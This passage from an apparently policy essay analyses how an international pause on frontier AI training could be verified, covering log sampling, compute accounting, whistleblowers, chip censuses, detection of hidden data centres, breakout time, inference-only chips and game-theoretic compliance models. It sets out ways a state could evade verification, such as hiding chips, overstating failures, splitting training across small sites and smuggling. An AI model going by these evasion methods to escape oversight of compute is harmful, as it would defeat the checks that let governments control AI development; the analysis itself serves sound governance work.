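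One per cent may also be too loose a standard. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1 per cent of the site's work over 90 days is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far below a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but if training methods improved sixfold a year, after two years it would be enough to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. To be equally confident of catching false entries that make up 0.1 per cent of the log, the verifier would have to re-run about 3,000 entries.

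### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

To find work missing from the log, the verifier has to compare what the chips could have done with what the operator declared, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Sensors measure which chips were active and for how long, and the verifier subtracts the time the declared jobs should have taken. The remainder could have gone to a secret run.

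Suppose the operator declares 2.8 × 10^26 operations over the 90 days. If a well-run site achieves 40 per cent of peak speed, this work would take 194 million of the 216 million chip-hours, leaving 10 per cent unexplained. If the operator could have achieved 45 per cent, the same work would have taken less time and 20 per cent would be unexplained, so an honest disagreement about efficiency can double the apparent gap.

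A verifier cannot confirm a pause from power readings alone, because a chip's power use has no simple relation to the number of useful operations it performs. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and the hardware. The verifier can narrow the estimate by modelling each declared job, or by checking whether the pattern of power use over time fits the job. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a verifier cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, by power use alone.

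The principle of the weakest check matters most here. A verifier may be 95 per cent sure of catching false entries that make up 1 per cent of a log, but this gives little assurance if 10 per cent of the chip-hours are missing from the log. At the rate in the example, the missing chip-hours would add up to 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Part of the appeal of restricted links is that they close much of this gap, because idle time on a pod that cannot join a large run is of little use for breaking the pause.

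### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

People who work at a site may notice what sensors miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. These counts probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

A whistleblower programme has to give these people a safe way to speak. An employee who suspects that her government is watching her cannot rely on an encrypted message from an office computer. Baker and colleagues would instead require the operator to regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier secures, so that a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant. There, an employee could check the operator's declarations against what she knew of her own work. Rewards and the promise of asylum would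 help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Inspectors would also interview staff directly and look for inconsistencies between their answers.

The sampling formula shows roughly how the chance of a report rises with the number of people who know of a violation. If 287 people knew and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if 20 people knew. In practice the chances are not independent, since a state that vets and watches one employee will probably vet and watch them all. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of these methods unclear. They also expect it to fall if AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know what is running.

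Staff provide a check that does not depend on the hardware. Someone who wants to tamper with a sensor or alter a chip's design usually needs help from engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

### Checking work without seeing it

Better evidence requires the operator to expose more valuable information. Chip counts reveal little, but a full re-run needs the model's code, data and weights. A rival that stole the weights would gain the model without paying to train it. To re-run answers from a model in service, the operator must keep customers' questions, some of them private, for longer than it otherwise might. Some of the chips may also be doing military work that a state would not show to any foreigner.

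The usual solution is to check the sensitive material inside a sealed environment and release only the verdict. Baker and colleagues describe a small trusted cluster that does this. The verifier supplies, secures and runs the machines, so it can trust the results. The operator controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, whether by cable, by radio or carried by a person. A pass or fail verdict on each of 300 samples amounts to 300 bits, while the weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes, so the operator can be fairly sure that no one is taking the model.

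Another version uses security features inside the chips. With Confidential Computing, each party encrypts its data and releases it only to a program that both have approved, and the hardware signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. That trial took place between partners, however, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current features would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

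Rival states may not agree on any processor that both can trust, so some recent designs are meant to work without one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a scheme in which the operator keeps its records and gives the verifier only signed hashes. When the verifier challenges a random subset, those records enter a secure environment where several machines repeat the same computation and compare results. A machine that one side had secretly altered would produce different results from the others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds physical isolation from outside networks and memory wiping. If the method works, each side needs to trust only some of the machines and a few parts simple enough to inspect.

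Sealed environments help less with military work, because a state may refuse to let its secrets enter one at all. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, which would at least let inspectors into the building. If the state then exempted the work on some of the site's chips from being re-run, restricting the links between those chips would greatly reduce the risk of a secret training run without anyone reading classified code. The state would, however, have to accept slower networks for its military work.

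### Six approaches and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues group the mechanisms into six approaches. They think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, and that if several were used together, the others would make up for one that failed.

Security features on the AI chip could give the most complete view, because the chip would sign a record of exactly what it ran. They are also the hardest to make trustworthy. Chip designers put speed first, a verifier may not trust the factory, and most hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. In the paper's example, replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

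Network taps and analogue sensors (which measure quantities such as power and heat) are separate approaches, but neither requires replacing the AI chips. Engineers can add the devices to existing machines and design them for security alone. Sensor readings are not enough on their own, so the verifier must also re-run computations on trusted chips. A verifier that wanted small margins of error might need millions of devices, one for every chip. One per server rack would mean far fewer devices but coarser readings.

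The remaining approaches, which need little or no new technology, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. National intelligence includes human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations. Intelligence services can work without the operator's consent, although a third country may find it hard to confirm what they report.

Baker and colleagues give no dates for these approaches, but Scher and Thiergart estimate how long the mechanisms would take to develop, counting from November 2024.

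| Mechanism | What it needs beyond today's chips | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections and counts | Inspectors | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between pods | Networking equipment and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Logs of what the chips ran | Record-keeping software | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Safe places to talk | Under 1 year |
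| Joint monitoring of entrances | Cameras and guards | Under 2 years |
| Matching power and network patterns to approved jobs | Sensors and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples | A cluster that both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that can serve models but not train them | New AI chips | 1 to 4 years |
| Chips that prove their location remotely | Well-protected keys, perhaps new AI chips | 2 to 4 years |
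| Secure processors that monitor or restrict AI chips | New devices in sealed enclosures, or new AI chips | 2 to 5 years |

The secure processors in the last row are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The version that could arrive soonest would enclose an ordinary AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a simpler processor that monitors it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a limited version, which only reports a chip's location, would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

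These rough estimates assume strong political will, cooperation from the parties, and that researchers do the necessary work. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the research problems on their list were receiving little or no attention. The $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 would have bought fewer than 140 H100 chips at the price above. Two years after the estimates were made, the slower mechanisms are therefore behind the estimated schedule.

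The faster mechanisms would be enough to start checking a pause on large pre-training runs. Inspectors could count the chips, restrict the links and interview the staff while the operator kept logs for later examination. They could not yet verify a limit on reinforcement learning or on the share of compute spent on capabilities. But Scher and Thiergart stress that access can make up for missing technology. An operator that lets inspectors read its code does not need to wait for a trusted cluster, so part of the delay comes from operators choosing to keep their code secret.

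### Prototypes and tests in 2026

The main question for the new hardware is whether it works against an operator trying to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that software could distinguish AI training from other work when the operator cooperated, but reported that nobody had systematically tested this against operators who disguised their work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) moved closer to such a test later in the year. It recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while training models, serving them and doing unrelated work. Some of the recordings included training hidden inside work declared as serving. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) belongs to the same line of research, which infers a chip's work from physical signals instead of relying on its software.

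A working data centre would be much harder to monitor than an instrumented test machine, because the sensors would have to handle thousands of chips, many kinds of jobs and constant software changes.

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the devices, then having the best available experts attack them, before manufacturing them in quantity. A flaw discovered after installation could affect every site at once. The early pilots do not need a treaty, since a company could volunteer one of its own clusters and invite outsiders to try to cheat the sensors.

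## How hidden chips and undeclared training could be found

A state could break a pause by obeying the rules at its declared data centres, where the sensors are, and training a model somewhere else. Inspectors might confirm that all 100,000 chips in the earlier example were serving customers and still know nothing about another 20,000 in an unreported building. Inspections at declared sites are therefore worth little unless the inspecting side also knows roughly how many chips exist.

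### Counting every chip

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made or imported − chips declared − chips exported, scrapped or broken

Small percentage errors matter because the total is so large. In a stock of 4 million chips, the number in RAND's costing example, an error of 1 per cent is 40,000 chips. A state could also cheat by overstating how many chips have failed. If 5 per cent of the stock fails each year, it can legitimately write off 200,000 chips, and by reporting 210,000 it could hide 10,000 working ones. Inspectors would have to collect the failed chips instead of accepting a list of them.

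Newly made chips are the easiest to account for. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. It considers tracking their output considerably easier than tracing chips already sold.

Auditors could make a second count from components, and they would learn more by counting memory and packaging than processors. According to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and a similar share of advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies, the processors themselves. A secret order for processors could therefore be hidden among orders for phones and ordinary computers, but a secret order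 for memory or packaging would be harder to hide because there are few other orders.

The records become much less reliable once chips leave the factory. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that US export controls regulate sales but do not verify where chips end up. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, in shipments that allegedly began in October 2022. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had taken a similar route with false paperwork. Investigators pieced both cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years later. An estimated $1 billion of Nvidia chips reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips,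 although the actual number depends on the mix of models and on how much of the money paid for servers.

Smuggling is a particular problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because the United States cannot use Nvidia's sales to work out how many chips China has. The people who know where the missing chips are would have to admit to a crime to register them. An amnesty for people who report their chips by a fixed date might help.

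Manufacturing, sales and tax records are better evidence. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that AI chips are expensive capital goods that leave a trail when companies make them, sell them and write them off against tax. A business that hid $10 million of computers from the US tax authorities would lose a large deduction. These records are good evidence about private companies, but a state running a secret project can alter its own tax records.

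Newer checks could narrow the gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place in about a year to test whether chips remain where they should be, whether their owners are legitimate and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. The US export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

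### Power, heat and people

Chips missing from the records still need electricity. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, 10,000 need 15, and 1,000 need 1.5. Nearly all of this power becomes heat. Cooling towers that removed 15 megawatts by evaporation would use more than 500 tonnes of water a day.

Analysts can look for the equipment that powers and cools large numbers of chips. Satellite images show new substations, rows of cooling units and backup generators, often while a site is still under construction. Thermal images show warm roofs and water outlets. Grid records may reveal a building that draws nearly the same power day and night.

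A site with 100,000 chips is very hard to conceal from all this. A smaller site drawing 15 megawatts is easier to hide, because that is an ordinary load for a factory and a thermal image cannot show whether the heat comes from computing. A careful state could put the chips inside an existing plant, generate its own power and release the heat into a river. Satellites are better at finding places to inspect than at proving what happens there. Permitted data centres also provide cover, and a reader commenting on *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a forum post by Koopmanschap and Barten, observed that monitoring gets harder if a pause still lets people use existing models.

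A hidden site that images miss may still be found through its purchases and the people who work on it. It needs transformers, cooling equipment and optical cables, and a supplier may notice that a small trading company has ordered enough for a large data centre. Intelligence services can follow such orders, intercept messages and recruit informants. A hidden site probably employs fewer people than an open one, and the state can choose them for their loyalty, so whistleblowers offer less assurance than at declared sites. But builders and engineers still have to be told something about the work, and some will have worked on AI before and may recognise what the site is for.

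### Adding up weak signals

Suppose that verifiers have five ways to notice a hidden site: a gap in the chip accounts, unexplained power use, satellite images, suspicious purchases and informants. Each has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the site within a year. If the chances are independent, the formula used earlier for sampling logs gives the chance that at least one succeeds:

detection = 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 per cent

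The five methods are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. A state that builds underground and generates its own power avoids both satellites and grid records, and strict secrecy keeps both buyers and staff quiet. If the five methods always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection would be 30 per cent, the same as with one method.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose half of all violators are careless and each method has a 50 per cent chance of catching them, while the other half are careful and each method has only a 10 per cent chance. The average for each method is still 30 per cent, but the combined chance of detection falls from 83 to 69 per cent. For careful violators alone, the combined chance is 41 per cent. A state that breaks a treaty over its most valuable technology is probably careful, so 41 per cent is the more useful figure for planning.

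Verifiers also have to avoid false accusations, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If each method has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, independent of the others, there will be at least one false alarm in 23 per cent of years. Waiting for two alarms before accusing anyone would cut that to about 2 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of detection from 83 per cent to 47 per cent. It would be better to let one alarm trigger a question or an inspection and require stronger evidence before anyone resumes training.

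### Detection time and breakout time

Detection also has to come soon enough. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. The forum post *AI breakout time* borrows this measure from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) stresses that each country must also be able to act in time once the other secretly advances, so the condition for a safe agreement is:

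detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, its most advanced released model. Using 100,000 chips for five months amounts to 500,000 chip-months. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of similar chips would take to repeat that run, now and after training methods have improved for two years at the rates used earlier.

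| Hidden chips | Today | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 years | 4.6 years | 14 months |
| 10,000 | 50 months | 5.6 months | 6 weeks |
| 40,000 | 12.5 months | 6 weeks | 11 days |

If verifiers have a 41 per cent chance of catching a careful violator each year, they have about an 89 per cent chance of doing so during the 50 months that a training run on 10,000 chips takes today. Two years later, at the lower rate of improvement, the run would take 5.6 months, so the chance would fall to 22 per cent even if the violator had become no better at hiding.

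The table may make breakout look too easy, because repeating Astra's run would not give a decisive advantage to a state that already had such a model. As ChinaTalk points out, each further step in capability requires several times more compute. If a decisive lead took ten times Astra's compute, every duration in the table would be ten times longer, and the 22 per cent would rise back to about 90. Verifiers would also have the months before training began to detect the violator collecting chips and preparing a building.

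Other changes work in the violator's favour. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, and notes that compute would keep growing even if both complied. Suppose one country hides 10,000 of its 4 million chips, or 0.25 per cent. If its total stock doubles each year and the hidden share stays the same, it will have 40,000 hidden chips after two years. That would cut its breakout time to a quarter, and better methods could shorten it further.

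Fithian thinks it would be very difficult to cheat on a training limit at the scale needed to advance the frontier, partly because, he says, all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. *We need a hardware moratorium now* says it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a chip factory). The two views are compatible if the hidden data centre is small. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

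These are judgements about a kind of project that nobody is known to have attempted, but smuggling cases provide some actual delays. In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors brought charges 34 months after the first alleged shipment. If a hidden data centre took as long to find, the delay would be shorter than the 50 months in the table but far longer than the 5.6. Detection under a treaty could be faster, because investigators in the smuggling case may have known before charges were brought, and they had far fewer resources than two superpowers would devote to a treaty. It could also be slower, because court cases leave out smugglers who were never caught.

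### Training spread across many small sites

A violator could split 10,000 chips across 100 buildings, with 100 in each. Each site would draw 150 kilowatts, about as much as a large shop, and satellites would have almost no chance of identifying it.

But every extra site needs a lease, equipment and someone to maintain it. If verifiers had a 50 per cent chance of finding the single large site, splitting it would help the violator only if each small site independently had less than a 0.7 per cent chance of being found. At 2 per cent per site, verifiers would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. One discovery might also lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers, payments or network connections.

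Splitting the chips across distant sites also slows training, because the links between the sites are slow. Better methods are reducing this slowdown, and *The Closing Window* lists distributed training among the developments that could lead governments to lose control and struggle to regain it.

However, spreading hidden chips across many sites does not make them harder to detect through chip accounting. If 10,000 chips are unaccounted for, the shortfall is the same whether they are in one building or a hundred. As training across distant sites improves, verifiers will have to rely less on satellites and more on chip accounting.

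### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions took this reasoning further in a working paper. They propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Three of the researchers explained the plan in the opinion piece in Mint. The piece also ran in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, under the names of Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday.

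The plan would begin with an agreement between the United States and China, preferably joined by other countries. Production of training-capable chips would stop, and governments would register the existing ones and check that nobody was using them for training. As factories produced more inference-only chips, operators would retire the training-capable ones. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed facilities.

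This approach would eventually remove the hardest task in the previous section, finding out whether an active chip is serving a model or training one. An inspector who knows that a chip can't train a frontier model has less need to know what it is doing. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, adds that the chips would stop an existing AI model from training its successor, just as they would stop a person.

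Some inference-only chips already exist. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto company Taalas, describes the HC1, a chip with the weights of one of Meta's smaller models built permanently into its circuits. Because nobody can change those weights, the chip cannot train a new version of the model. Taalas claimed that the chip generates text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test. Such chips are a poor investment today because better models soon replace the one they contain. A pause on new models would remove much of that drawback.

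The HC1 also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If most inference-only chips were like it, legitimate demand for both would fall, and a factory still producing them in quantity would attract attention. Other designs might still need them.

The plan relies on several bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths come from a few countries, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad.

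These bottlenecks give governments considerable power over new factories and chips. They have less effect on machines that chipmakers already own, so inspectors would also have to watch production inside the factories, as the opinion piece acknowledges. Fithian thinks that if China refused to take part, other countries could slow it down a great deal but would find it much harder to impose a pause.

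The problem is more manageable with smaller countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect projects in countries that refused to join. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also depends on tracking chips and their use.

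#### Existing chips

Stopping production does nothing about the millions of training-capable chips already in use. The opinion piece concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Operators would have to keep the old chips running until replacements arrived. During those years, verifiers would need the same link limits, logs and inspections as under any other pause. Fithian admits that the tools are still in development.

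Chip failures would shrink a hidden stockpile, but only slowly. If 10 per cent of the working chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 3,500 out of 10,000 would still work after ten years.

#### Better training methods

Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, after ten years Astra's training run would take fewer than nine chip-months instead of 500,000, and a single server with eight chips could repeat it in about a month. No chip census could be accurate enough to rule out one hidden server.

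The pause would probably slow these gains, because researchers test many new methods on large training runs and would have fewer chips for those tests. But even at 1.5x a year, 1,000 chips could repeat Astra's run in less than nine months by the end of the decade. At 1.2x a year, they would need almost seven years. The claim that a pause could hold for a decade therefore has much less support than the claim that it could hold for a few years, because it requires efficiency gains to slow to a small fraction of the rates assumed earlier, or verifiers to find nearly all the remaining chips. Such a sharp slowdown is harder to count on because approved models could help researchers look for better methods throughout the pause.

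#### Cost and the uses that remain

Replacing a large fleet of chips before it wears out would be expensive, even if inference-only chips cost less than the Nvidia chips in RAND's example. A fixed model would also be expensive to correct. The HC1 can store small adjustments, but its main weights are permanent, so a serious flaw could mean throwing the chips away. Its model has 8 billion weights, and a trillion-weight model would need about 125 chips at the same density. The companies whose models governments approved could also become privileged monopolies. According to the opinion piece, regulation would have to prevent this.

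Running existing models much faster could also make them more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained below 10^25 FLOP can sometimes match frontier models if its operator lets it reason at length, make many attempts or work with other software. Cheap, fast inference chips would make all three easier. A hardwired pause would therefore stop new frontier models from appearing without freezing AI capability at its present level.

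Holliday says the researchers studied only a situation in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused. Their plan therefore covers how the two rivals might keep a pause, but not how they would come to want one. Holliday does think a temporary American pause might make China interested.

### Which limits could start now

Current detection methods are good enough for a ban on training runs much larger than Astra's. Such a run needs either a very large site, which satellites and electricity records would probably reveal, or a smaller site running for so many years that it would probably be discovered before the run finished. Governments could also begin to monitor or limit the production of training-capable chips, because they know where the factories are. Neither the ban nor the production controls would require a complete census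 of chips first.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP is more doubtful. By the compute formula, 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days to reach it today, but only 32 days in two years if the time needed falls threefold each year. The cap could start now if both sides accepted that it would soon become unreliable and used the time before then to register their chips. Much lower caps would fail from the start. A thousand chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 290 days, or one of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, while drawing only 1.5 megawatts.

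Inspectors need to know what chips are doing to verify limits on reinforcement learning, limits on the share of compute used for capabilities, or waiting periods before a new model can work on its successor. They cannot learn this about sites they have not found, so such limits between rival states will have to wait until all but a small number of chips are accounted for.

A government has more options with companies under its own laws. It can demand their tax and purchase records, question their staff and punish false statements. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The United States would still have no proof of what China was doing.

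A census of chips would support all these limits, and it gets harder each year that new chips leave the factories unrecorded. It could begin before the parties agree on what to limit, and neither would have to slow its training.

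## How the order of steps changes each developer's incentives

A and B would learn more about each other from a census of chips, but each would still have to choose whether to keep a limit or break it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan recalls that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Enemies can cooperate if each expects to do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. The order of steps matters because it changes what each side can expect.

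### When honesty pays

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A and B agree to restrain their training, and each then decides in secret whether to comply. If nobody notices a breach, A's results are:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | s = 4 | −ℓ = −8 |
| A cheats | t = 10 | 0 |

The results are symmetric for A and B. If both cheat, they are racing, which counts as zero for each. If both show restraint, each gets 4 because restraint reduces a danger they share. If only one cheats, there is a probability d that someone catches the breach in time to respond, in which case both race and get zero.

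Suppose A is sure that B will comply. A gets s by complying too. If it cheats, it gets t only when nobody catches it, so it expects (1 − d)t. Honesty pays when s ≥ (1 − d)t, which rearranges to:

d ≥ 1 − s/t

With s = 4 and a prize for cheating of t = 10, d must be at least 0.6. If t doubled to 20, d would have to be at least 0.8.

A deal can pass this test at first and fail it later. In the earlier example of 10,000 hidden chips, two years of improvements in training methods cut the chance of catching a careful violator from about 89 to 22 per cent. In the model, A would comply at 89 per cent and cheat at 22 per cent, even though its aims had not changed.

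Gan solves a fuller version of this game for two countries. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a successful breakout 3.2 and racing 1. Subtracting 1 from each figure, so that racing counts as zero, gives s = 1.5 and t = 2.2, and the formula requires a detection probability of only 32 per cent. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring is enough against a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but protects poorly against one that misjudges the odds or values victory more than expected. Gan also says that some of the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence.

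In Gan's game, neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. The spending needed rises during a pause because growing compute shortens breakout time. In the main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

### Trading trust for verification

A cannot usually be sure that B will comply. Let p be the probability that A assigns to it. If A complies, it gets s with probability p. With probability 1 − p, B cheats, and A loses ℓ unless someone catches B in time. Complying is therefore worth ps − (1 − p)(1 − d)ℓ. Cheating is worth p(1 − d)t, because A gains nothing if B cheats as well. Complying is at least as good when:

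p ≥ (1 − d)ℓ / [s − (1 − d)(t − ℓ)]

| Chance of catching a breach in time (d) | Trust that A needs (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

Verification and trust can replace each other because A suffers only if B cheats and nobody catches it in time. A can accept a greater chance that B will cheat if A is more likely to find out, and it can accept weaker inspections if it trusts B more. Perfect verification makes trust unnecessary, but even perfect trust cannot make up for a d below 0.6, because A would then be tempted to exploit B.

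The case for putting verification first is that if A and B raise d from 0.7 to 0.9 before they restrain anything, joining is still worth the risk for a developer that thinks its rival has only a one-in-four chance of complying.

Putting the limit first looks much weaker in this model. If A stops before B has promised anything, B gets 10 by racing on and 4 by stopping, so A's pause alone gives B no reason to stop. The pause can still change B's choice by changing what B believes about A, or by offering B a continuing exchange that B would lose if it raced.

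### What a costly signal tells a rival

Suppose some developers do not fear the technology. Mutual restraint is worth nothing to them, and they would join an agreement only to cheat. B cannot tell whether A is one of these opportunists. A could try to reassure B by pausing unilaterally, which would lower A's payoff by 3.

If the pause persuades B to restrain itself, an honest A gains 4, while an opportunistic A gains (1 − d) × 10 by cheating afterwards. At d = 0.8 the opportunist would gain only 2, so it would not give up 3 for it, and B could reasonably conclude that a developer that paused was honest. At d = 0.5 the opportunist would gain 5, so it would give up more than an honest developer would to look honest.

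This example fits the central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy actors will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts, though people playing for laboratory stakes are very different from governments.

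In the example, A's unilateral pause reassures B only if B could probably catch A cheating later. Advocates of limit first therefore have a reason to want some verification early, even if they would not wait for it. B learns very little from a conditional pledge alone, since an honest developer and an opportunist can both make one without giving anything up. B may learn more if A admits outside evaluators, because A gives up some secrecy by doing so.

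### Splitting the exchange into steps

A and B could instead divide the agreement into three equal steps and check after each one whether the other complied. A breach at any step ends the exchange. A developer that cheats on the first step now gains a third of 10, or 3.3, but loses the benefit of all later restraint, worth 4. Complying on the first step is therefore the better choice, even if nobody could detect a breach while it was happening.

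This reasoning fails if both developers know which step is last. On the third and last step, cheating gains 3.3 and forfeits only that step's 1.3, so both cheat. Both can foresee this during the second step, so they have no future cooperation to protect and cheat then too. By the same logic, both cheat on the first.

One remedy is to leave the end open. If there is always a probability q of another equal step, a developer does better by being honest when q ≥ 1 − s/t, or 0.6 here. The prospect of further dealings deters cheating, as detection did in the single exchange. That prospect weakens as a pause with a fixed end date nears its end. It also weakens when a developer is close to a decisive advantage, because that developer may never need to deal with its rival again. War on the Rocks raises a similar concern, noting that some arms control agreements rested partly on accepting parity, and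 that a race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

The other remedy is to give both developers enough reason to comply with the last step even though no step follows it. If A and B can detect a breach of the last step with a probability of 0.6, both will comply with it, and they will again have a reason to comply with the earlier steps so that the later ones go ahead. The table compares equal steps with steps that double in size, covering one, two and four sevenths of the whole.

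| | Gain from cheating | Restraint forfeited | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Equal steps: 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Equal steps: 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Doubling steps: 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Doubling steps: 2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Doubling steps: 3 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

A staged exchange therefore lets the parties begin before verification is good enough for a full agreement. They still need that verification by the last step, which requires the same 0.6 as a single exchange, however small the step is.

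Starting small also reduces the trust needed at the outset. If violations go undetected during the first step and a rival that complies once will keep complying, A needs a p of 0.8 to start a sequence of equal steps, but only 0.31 to start one with steps that double each time. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a more general conclusion about long partnerships in which neither side knows the other's type. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

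The types also separate quickly in those equilibria. According to a research summary on Grantome, low early stakes may lead a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat early, when it can do little harm. The summary gives treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Charles Osgood's Cold War proposal also relied on small, graduated steps, though one side would take them without waiting for a bargain. But an opportunist may comply with several small steps to cheat on a large one. A good record shows that cheating was not worthwhile at the earlier stakes, but it is weak evidence of what the developer will do when the stakes are four times as high.

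### Inspection that reveals too much

In the model so far, better detection does not harm the developer under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the harm it can do is the main obstacle to arms control. In their theory, a deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned.

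To add this roughly to the illustration, suppose perfect inspection would make a developer lose secrets worth 5, and weaker inspection proportionately less. The developer loses the secrets whether or not it cheats, so honesty still requires d to be at least 0.6. But it will not join if the lost secrets are worth more than the 4 it gains from mutual restraint, so it will accept a d of at most 0.8. A and B can therefore agree on any d between 0.6 and 0.8. If perfect inspection would make each lose secrets worth 8, neither would accept a d above 0.5, so they could not agree.

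Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the arming state can become more transparent until the risk of discovery deters it from cheating. Their evidence includes Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

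In their account, the trade-off is worst when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place near other secrets. Both problems apply to AI, because training models resembles serving them to users and some data centres do military work. Private ownership of most frontier laboratories helps a little, since inspectors at a company's site are less likely to come across state secrets.

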